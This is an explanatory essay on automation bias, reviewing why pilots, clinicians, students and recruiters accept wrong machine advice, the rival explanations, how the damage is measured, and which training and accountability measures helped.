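# Automation bias: why professionals accept wrong AI advice, and what gets them to check it

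## What automation bias is and how people explain it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. The term comes from research on airline pilots in the 1990s, and later studies found the same behaviour in doctors, medical students and people labelling data. It matters most where an organisation relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes.

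In a recent case, West Midlands Police wrote a report in October 2025 for Birmingham's safety advisory group, a committee that advises on large public events, about a coming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. According to the report, Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but that match never happened. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee from the force had traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The interviewee called it a hallucination, the usual word for a fluent AI statement with no basis in fact. The chief constable had repeatedly told Parliament that the force did not use AI, but he later admitted that it had, as Computing reported in *West Midlands police admit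 AI error*.

A quick look at a fixture list would have exposed the mistake. Cooke found that the force had not properly validated all its material, some of which had never passed through its own intelligence structure. A committee of MPs criticised the force for failing to carry out "even basic due diligence" on key information, LBC reported. Automation bias is only part of the explanation, though. The advisory group had recommended on 16 October that visiting fans get no tickets, eight days before it received the report containing the invented match. Cooke also thought that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's whole assessment of the visiting fans.

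### The terms

Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. The police made one with the Copilot line, and so did pilots in the simulator studies that gave the term its meaning, when they shut down a healthy engine on the advice of an automated checklist. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot whose aircraft drifts from its planned altitude. The altimeter reading visibly differs from the flight plan, but no alert sounds and the pilot does nothing.

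An error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments show a discrepancy, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. Jovchevski and colleagues count information as available if someone with the expertise of the role could recognise it as contradictory by making the effort. They exclude information that the person had no realistic chance to consult, even if it was stored in a database. They apply this test to Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved some of these targets within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias.

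Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. This definition needs a standard for how much checking is enough. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues recount in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that early researchers borrowed one from signal processing. Under the sampling theorem, one must sample a changing signal more than twice per cycle of its fastest variation to reconstruct it. An operator who looks at a gauge less often than that can miss changes in the reading between looks.

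Researchers use the terms "automation bias" and "complacency" inconsistently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, so the two terms nearly match commission and omission. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, apply automation bias to both errors and argue that it depends on attentional processes similar to those behind complacency. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use the words interchangeably. Keeping them separate is more useful because complacency describes how someone checks and automation bias describes what they end up doing, so an operator can be complacent yet make no errors if the machine happens to be right all day.

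Overreliance, the most common term in research on AI advice, means accepting machine advice more often than its accuracy warrants. Unlike automation bias, it can occur even when the person has no contrary evidence available.

### Evidence never looked at and evidence discounted

People can make the same commission error in different ways. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person follows the machine's advice without consulting the evidence against it, and strong automation bias when the person has paid attention to that evidence and follows the advice anyway.

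Their example of the weak kind is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no software advice. The students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information they could have used to check the advice.

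In a pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory AI recommendation 67 times. Twenty-nine of those switches improved the estimate. In the other 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates, the experts replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one, which is the strong form of automation bias.

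One objection is that these pathologists may have been sensible to defer. Someone who is unsure of their own estimate and has seen the software do well has a reason to defer to it, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is well calibrated depends on how well the machine performs, not on how users feel about their own judgment. They give the hypothetical example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The officer then yields to a scoring system, despite knowing that it was built on data with too few such applicants. Low confidence does not excuse the officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

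The loan officer is a convincing example, but most of the pathologists may not resemble him. There were 29 good switches and 38 bad ones, which is close to a coin toss, and these counts don't show that an expert could have told good from bad at the time. Better evidence comes from a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite. Participants saw a stranger's record of past choices, judged whether the stranger would cooperate, and then received advice. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The AI label swayed many of these people even though they had contrary evidence and had drawn the right inference from it.

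Weak and strong bias need different explanations. In weak bias the person did not look, and a lack of time, effort or practice in looking may be enough to explain why. None of these can explain strong bias, because the person did look, so one has to explain why they gave the machine's advice more weight than what they saw. The remedies differ too, since putting the contrary evidence on the screen may cure weak bias without affecting strong bias. A case can also fall between the two, when someone looks at a reading but fails to take it in. Jovchevski and colleagues, following Parasuraman and Manzey, note that there is little evidence on how often commission errors come from such failures and how often from giving the machine too much weight.

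### Four explanations

The attitude account, also called the overtrust account, holds that people accept errors because they trust the machine too much. Trust here is the attitude of expecting a system to help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. A good reputation and a run of good results both increase it. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin before they had used either. Telling participants why the aid might err then raised their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. On this account, the remedy is to lower people's trust to match the machine's reliability.

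According to the habit account, people learn to stop checking because their checks rarely find an error. Suppose a system errs once in 200 cases. Someone who checks every case finds nothing wrong in 199 of them, and each fruitless check makes the next one a little less likely. People can form this habit without overrating the system. A nurse may sincerely believe that the dosing software is unreliable and still have stopped looking up the doses. Competing work speeds up the process. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

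The fast-thinking account, or cognitive-heuristic account, distinguishes two ways of reaching an answer. In fast thinking, an answer comes to mind at once and without felt effort, as when someone recognises a face. In deliberate thinking, a person works step by step and keeps several facts in mind, which takes time, as when checking a column of figures. Psychologists dispute how cleanly the mind divides this way, but the account needs only the rough contrast. People tend to avoid the effort of deliberate thinking, and a machine's answer makes that easy. Because the answer is complete and looks reasonable, they never start the deliberate thinking that might have found the flaw. The researchers who studied the pilots defined automation bias in these terms, as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking.

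Mikhaylova and colleagues offer a more exact version. They treat overreliance as a form of base rate neglect, the well-documented failure to consider how common something is before weighing new evidence about it. Write H for the hypothesis that a patient has a disease and E for a machine's warning. Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease after the warning:

p(H|E) = recall × p(H) / [recall × p(H) + false positive rate × p(not H)]

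Recall is the share of real cases that the machine flags. Take a disease that 10 in 1,000 patients have, and a machine with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, about 8%. A doctor who considers only the 90% has replaced a hard question, how likely a flagged patient is to be ill, with an easier one, how often the machine flags sick patients. The proposal is attractive because it identifies what the person leaves out, but Mikhaylova and colleagues present it as a model, and the prototype interface has yet to be tested.

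According to the neurological claim, which appears mainly in popular writing, automation bias is a change in the brain, or a fixed feature of it, that instruction and motivation cannot affect. The You On AI Field Guide's *Automation Complacency* calls complacency "a neurological response, not a moral failure" and says that training and exhortation cannot override it, because the brain prunes circuits that a person no longer exercises. All behaviour involves the brain, so the word "neurological" adds nothing until someone says which of its several possible meanings they intend. The claim's practical content is its prediction that instruction will fail. Parasuraman and Manzey had already concluded from their review that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but their conclusion was about behaviour and would hold equally well if the cause were habit. Slow loss of unused circuits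 might explain deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automation, but it cannot easily explain why medical students accept bad advice from a prescribing system they are using for the first time.

The table gives the predictions that follow from each account in its simplest form.

| Account | Training | Incentives | Experience | Measured trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
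| Attitude | Works if it brings trust into line with the machine's accuracy | Little effect unless they change opinions of the machine | Seeing the machine err reduces acceptance | People who trust more accept more errors |
| Habit | Warnings fade; practice at catching real errors lasts longer | Work while checking earns a reward | Long error-free use makes checking rarer | Weak link, since people can distrust and still not check |
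| Fast thinking | Works if it sets off deliberate thinking at the right moment | Work if the person has the knowledge to find the error | Helps when the right answer comes quickly to an expert | Weaker link than willingness to make an effort |
| Neurological claim | No effect | No effect | Longer use of automation makes things worse | No particular link |

Few researchers hold only one of these accounts, and the accounts can reinforce each other. People may skip the first check because they trust the system, and later ones out of habit. For example, Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 only a fairly weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and committing commission errors. In the same group's earlier work, such beliefs had strongly predicted compliance. The group attributed the difference to the earlier participants having all the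 relevant data within easy reach. People's beliefs about the machine decide whether they overrule it when the evidence is in plain sight, but effort and attention matter more when they have to look for it. This is close to the distinction between strong and weak bias.

The findings on experience are also hard to explain with a single cause. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a mammogram study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI, and a pilot study in which more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. One possible explanation is that expertise helps people recognize wrong advice, but after years of using reliable equipment they stop checking for problems when it gives no alert.

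Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also give several possible causes in the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to produce. They say that users may overlook signs of error or think the system's judgment is better than their own, and they call the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of the bias. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The first result fits the fast-thinking account and the second fits the attitude account. The first is stronger evidence of cause, because an experimenter can vary the effort a correction takes but can only measure people's existing attitudes. Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence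 of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions, and that there are still few long-term studies of how AI use affects people's judgment.

### Three ways to count the damage

Published figures for automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. To see how these counts differ, suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, writes down a judgment on each, then sees a machine's advice and gives a final answer. The machine is right on 80 scans and wrong on 20.

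| | Scans | Radiologist right before advice | Radiologist right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Machine wrong | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 86 |

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans with a machine's advice. The machine is wrong on 20 of them, and the radiologist's final answer matches the machine's on 8 of those 20. The share of wrong advice accepted is then 40%. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe this kind of count as the most common experimental measure, but their wording divides by all cases, which gives 8%. The measure also includes errors that the machine did not cause. Suppose that in 3 of the 8 cases, the radiologist had already made the same mistake alone.

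That leaves 5 cases in which a correct judgment changed to a wrong one after the advice. Rosbach and colleagues' 38 pathology estimates are a count of this kind, which comes closest to showing the machine's influence on an individual decision. The rate again depends on the divisor, since 5 is 5% of all scans but a third of the 15 on which the radiologist was initially right and the machine wrong. To get this count, the experimenter has to ask for a judgment before showing the advice, and people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it straight away.

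The remaining measure is how far accuracy falls below the unaided baseline, which is how well people do the same task without machine advice. On the 20 scans where the machine erred, the radiologist got 15 right without advice and 10 with it, a fall of 25 percentage points. The baseline has to come from the same scans, or equally hard ones, because machines may err most on cases that people also find difficult. Across all 100 scans, the advice still helped, raising the number right from 75 to 86.

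Many experiments don't measure how accurate people are without advice. They give some participants good advice and others bad advice, and compare the two groups. In the example, that would mean comparing 95% accuracy (76 of 80) with 50% (10 of 20), a gap of 45 points. Because the radiologist was right on 75% of scans unaided, 20 of those points come from good advice helping and 25 from bad advice doing harm. Without that baseline, there is no way to separate the two effects. If the radiologist had been right on only half of the scans unaided, bad advice would have done no harm, and the same 45-point gap would have come entirely from the good advice.

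This confusion is easy to find in print. In a newsletter on healthcare innovation, Patel describes a trial in which 44 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases. Half the physicians received error-free ChatGPT suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases. Patel calls the first half the control group, attributes the second half's lower accuracy to "AI exposure", and concludes that the problem is neurobiological. But both groups received AI suggestions, so the comparison shows that bad suggestions led to worse diagnoses than good ones did. It doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no suggestions.

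People also reject good advice, as the radiologist in the example did on 4 of the 80 scans where the machine was right. Researchers call this tendency algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues cite findings that people who have watched an algorithm make mistakes will avoid it even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. Any remedy for automation bias can make people more likely to reject good advice. A radiologist who ignored the machine completely would never change a correct judgment to a wrong one on its advice, but would read 75 scans correctly instead of 86.

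## Airline pilots and the false engine-fire advice

In the late 1980s, US accident investigators cited improper use of checklists as a factor in several aircraft accidents. One response was the electronic checklist, which tracks items the crew has skipped. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) looked at whether this solution created new problems, comparing two kinds of electronic checklist with a paper one in a simulated flight involving an engine shutdown. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who made the same error with a paper checklist.

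These percentages probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appears to be the same simulation. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine short-haul trip of four legs. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, another marked items complete automatically, and a paper checklist served as the control. If four crews used each checklist, 75% would mean three crews and 25% would mean one. With four errors among two groups of four crews, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The experiment shows that trained crews can make this mistake, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, or of how much the automated checklist increased the error rate.

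Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who used a checklist. They concluded that working from memory and relying on an automated checklist both discourage crews from gathering information. A crew working from memory has no machine to trust, so part of the problem may be that any ready-made procedure makes it easy to act without looking at the engine readings.

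### Professional pilots and cues that were never there

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a study of pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, despite a reminder of five other indicators of a fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the group's research. This doesn't show that they would follow every false instruction. A pilot may reasonably act on a fire warning that is only probably true, judging that losing a healthy engine is less dangerous than leaving a burning one running.

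As mentioned earlier, more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors. This is only a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign experience, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation bias is a beginner's mistake.

When the pilots later described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to remember cues that they expected but that had not been present. A pilot who shuts down an engine may therefore sincerely report having seen confirmation of the fire when there was none. The false memory could form during the event, if the warning affects what the pilot sees, or afterwards, as the pilot reconstructs a sensible decision. Either way, people's own reports of whether they checked are unreliable.

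### Students with and without an automated aid

None of this shows how many of the same problems pilots would have missed without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in 1999, with students. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map and other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but said the map and gauges were always accurate.

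The eight flights included 100 events. The aid gave correct instructions for 88, gave no instruction for six that needed a response, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The table shows the average number of correct responses in each group.

| | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
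| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Ordinary lapses of attention therefore cannot explain most of the omission errors. (Skitka's discussion implies a miss rate of 35% with the aid, which does not match the averages in the results.) The scoring was also lenient, because any response to these events counted as noticing them, even pressing the wrong button.

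The aided students followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. Skitka gives no comparison figure for the unaided students because they had no aid to follow. But subtracting their other scores from their total leaves almost exactly six correct responses on the same six events, so they apparently had no trouble with them.

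Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who used it gained about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost about six when it was silent or wrong, for a net gain of five. That balance depends on how often the aid fails and how serious each failure is. In this experiment a missed gauge counted the same as any other event, but in an aircraft one missed warning could outweigh many small gains.

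### Crews, training and accountability

Airlines already have a second pilot, who might be expected to catch such errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. The aid again failed silently six times and gave six wrong instructions.

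Pairs were no better than individuals at catching either kind of failure. Across the experiment, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Pairs may have done no better because of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Another possible reason is that a second person adds little if that person is also busy. Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study in which the errors persisted among professional two-pilot crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison. The student experiment had only eight crews in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

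The experimenters also varied the training. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group was also told that they must check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The third group followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for students told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect.

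So explaining the errors helped in a way that an order alone did not, although the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training did not reduce omission errors. A wrong instruction gives a person a definite moment to check, but catching a silent failure requires continual monitoring. The experiment lasted a single session, so it did not test whether the benefit would last through months of uneventful work.

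Results on accountability look contradictory because the researchers measured it in different ways. In the 1998 pilot study, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same association among students and commercial pilots. This association does not show that accountability caused the checking, because careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots who remembered checking may also have been more likely to say they felt accountable.

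Assigned accountability did reduce errors among students in a separate experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. It helped when students had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a later thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins counts this experiment as evidence of a benefit but considers its relevance to today's systems unclear. The claim in some papers that accountability does not help therefore holds for the 1998 pilots but not for these students.

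The two results may be compatible. Professional pilots already answer to their airline and their passengers, so an experimenter's instruction may add little, while a student earning course credit starts with almost nothing at stake. The effect probably also depends on what people are judged on, since being judged on accuracy gives them a reason to look at the gauges and being judged on speed might give them a reason not to. The social pressure in these experiments was much milder than the legal penalties some professionals face for failing to check.

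### Saving effort or trusting too much

Mosier and Skitka's explanation is a version of the fast-thinking account. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal article on the crew experiment, describes automation bias as a case of the general human tendency to minimize mental effort. On this view, people can show the bias without believing that the aid's judgment is better than their own, which fits the weak link the group found between such beliefs and commission errors.

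To test this explanation, Skitka asked whether people see the contrary evidence and discount it, or fail to look for it. She wrote a scenario based on the 1992 engine incident and gave it to 70 students. In the scenario, a computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario. The versions differed in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges, and in the distance to an airport.

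Scores ran from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Because the versions were balanced, a student who favoured neither source would average zero. The group averaged 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. In similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor, 69 and 61 other students averaged −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people do not automatically discount other evidence when a computer disagrees with it. She argued that participants in the flying task had probably followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges.

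The scenarios are good evidence against a general preference for computers, but a weaker test of overtrust. Skitka had told the students exactly how reliable the computer was, which removed the misjudgment that causes the errors according to the attitude account. The average also hid a split in the aircraft scenario, where scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33 because some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

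In the car and reactor scenarios, where one source recommended an action and the other implied that nothing was wrong, students tended to follow the source that recommended action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Skitka noted that in the earlier flying experiments, the aid had usually told people to act while the instruments implied that they should do nothing, or something different. Some apparent automation bias may therefore have been a preference for action, which would also help explain why pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning.

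Skitka's questionnaire results from the 1999 experiment support the attitude account more than she recognised. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had helped them respond accurately made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). Those who thought it had given more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka wrote that students who considered the aid most reliable were the least likely to err, but the negative correlation means that they tended to make more commission errors.

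These correlations don't establish that trust caused the lack of checking, because the students answered the questionnaire after the flights. A student who never checked the aid would have noticed few of its mistakes and might have rated it highly for that reason. The belief that the aid improved accuracy was also true for the group as a whole. Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with agreement that the aid had let the student off-load responsibility, which fits the effort explanation at least as well as the trust explanation.

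The students also underrated the aid, estimating on average that its instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. All the aided students correctly recalled that the gauges and map were accurate, yet they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. A conscious belief that the aid was more reliable than the instruments cannot explain why they followed them.

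Parasuraman and Manzey's version of overtrust is harder to rule out. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they describe complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system", and allow that these responses may be unconscious. Overtrust could then be why people stop looking at the instruments, which Skitka attributes to saving effort. Parasuraman and Manzey also report that bias increases when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the person's analysis. Either account can explain this, since a specific recommendation may inspire more trust and also leaves less work to do.

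If trust can be unconscious, the students' low reliability estimates do not rule out the attitude account. But if the only sign of someone's trust is that they follow the machine, trust cannot also explain why they follow it. To test the account, researchers need to measure trust separately, before the errors occur.

The effort account also has a weakness, because it does not easily explain why the "Verify" prompt failed. The gauges were already on the screen, so checking required little more than a glance, and the prompt appeared just when a glance would have helped. Perhaps even a glance was too much effort while students were following a moving target. Or perhaps students learned to ignore the prompt because it accompanied every instruction, right or wrong, which would fit the habit account better. Skitka recorded the students' button presses but not where they looked, so we cannot tell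 from her data whether a student ignored the gauges or glanced at them and followed the aid anyway.

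## How checking fades when automation is usually right

The habit account predicts that people who work beside a steady machine will get worse at catching its failures over time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

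After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. High reliability alone cannot explain the difference, because the constant reliability was sometimes low. People may monitor a machine less closely once they know what to expect from it, even if it isn't very reliable.

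When monitoring was the only task, though, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. In this simulation, fruitless checks apparently wore away the habit of checking only when other work competed for attention. Medicine may be different. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as interpreting heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Checking a scan may mean rereading all of it, which takes far more effort than glancing at a gauge.

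### Meeting failures in training

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulation that records what people look at. Participants supervise a space capsule's life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and names the fault. To verify the diagnosis, participants have to click on gauges and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings are relevant to each diagnosis, so they could judge whether participants had checked enough.

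Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this simulation and warned them all that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to flag two of the ten faults in training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had received only the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced misses in training. The students who had experienced misses had also been looking at more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

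The aid missed another fault later in the test, and this time 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one failure during the test as the others had from their training.

Training with missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who accepted it had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings for earlier diagnoses, compared with 89% among those who caught the error.

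The same laboratory had previously tried the opposite training. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not monitor more closely while the aid was silent. Both experiments were small and could have missed a modest effect. Still, if the failures had lowered students' trust in the whole machine, students should have been more careful with both functions. They seem to have learned which function needed watching, so training would have to include failures of each one.

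### Looking without taking in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran two larger experiments with the same simulation. In one, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had explicitly told them to check. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault, so the aid caused most of these errors.

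Checking had faded only partly. Over the two hours, the aided students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening more than 93% of those they needed to settle the diagnosis. That looks more like efficiency than neglect. They did skip more when checking was harder, completing 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

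Yet 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. This suggests that they didn't notice the conflict, since someone who noticed it and decided to side with the aid would probably have paused.

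In the other experiment, Manzey and Reichenbach's team stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven had accepted it. Six of them had skipped necessary readings. Four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly, including three who said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it.

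Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". As with the pilots' false memories of a fire, the cause is unclear. The students may never have taken in the flow reading, or may have taken it in and then remembered what fitted their decision. The timing in the other experiment makes the first explanation more likely.

Strong automation bias, where someone knows the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway, therefore accounts for perhaps one error in 11 here. It may be more common in work like the pathologists', where the evidence is open to interpretation and an expert can more easily defer to the machine. The result is also a problem for employers who monitor checking by logging which screens people open, because such a log would have shown nothing wrong with five of the 11 students.

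### A longer run of correct advice

The experiment with 88 students also tested the habit account directly. Half the students saw five correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end, and half saw 20. Some students in each half had seen another wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
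|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The error rate was 5% among students who had experienced an earlier automation failure and 20% among the others. With only 11 errors in all, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in 20. But the students who had experienced a failure also checked more, opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others.

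The longer run of correct advice had no significant effect. Among students with no earlier failure, errors were less common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, the opposite of what the habit account predicts. Students' checking of the necessary readings also did not decline significantly during the session. But two hours is a short time to form a habit, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years.

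Students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed near its maximum even as their trust returned. The attitude account doesn't easily explain this, because renewed trust should have reduced checking. One failure seems to have created a habit of checking that lasted longer than the distrust.

These results also qualify the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Practice can help if it includes failures, though it may not if the aid never fails. Most students in this experiment caught the error even without practicing on failures. Manzey and colleagues attribute this partly to individual differences like those that questionnaires on readiness to be complacent try to measure.

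### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People may also base their effort on what they know about a machine's quality. To test this, Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each candidate was good enough at mathematics for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, which let him record their effort.

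He randomly assigned recruiters to work with an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, a perfect one, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback and then judged 32 without feedback. The main analysis left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters with the 75% AI followed its advice less often than those with the 85% AI and spent more time on each application. They also clicked more, though that difference was less clear. So effort fell as the AI's quality rose. But having an AI did not always reduce effort, since recruiters with the 75% AI also spent more time than those with no AI, possibly because mediocre advice gave them one more thing to evaluate.

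The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the following figures from Dell'Acqua's regression results.

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters with the worse AI were ahead by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Their advantage was significant only on a ten-point scale that also reflected how confident they were in each decision. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking". Collins also quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua found that both kinds of AI improved accuracy on average.

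Recruiters who always followed the better AI, even when it was wrong, would have scored about 85%. The recruiters who actually had it scored 74%, so they must have overruled it in at least one case in ten, usually when it was right. Dell'Acqua reports a further analysis in which following the better AI more often reduced accuracy. That analysis assumes that the type of AI affected accuracy only through how often recruiters followed it, but the type of AI also determined how good the advice was. Collins concludes that the recruiters with the better AI followed it too little.

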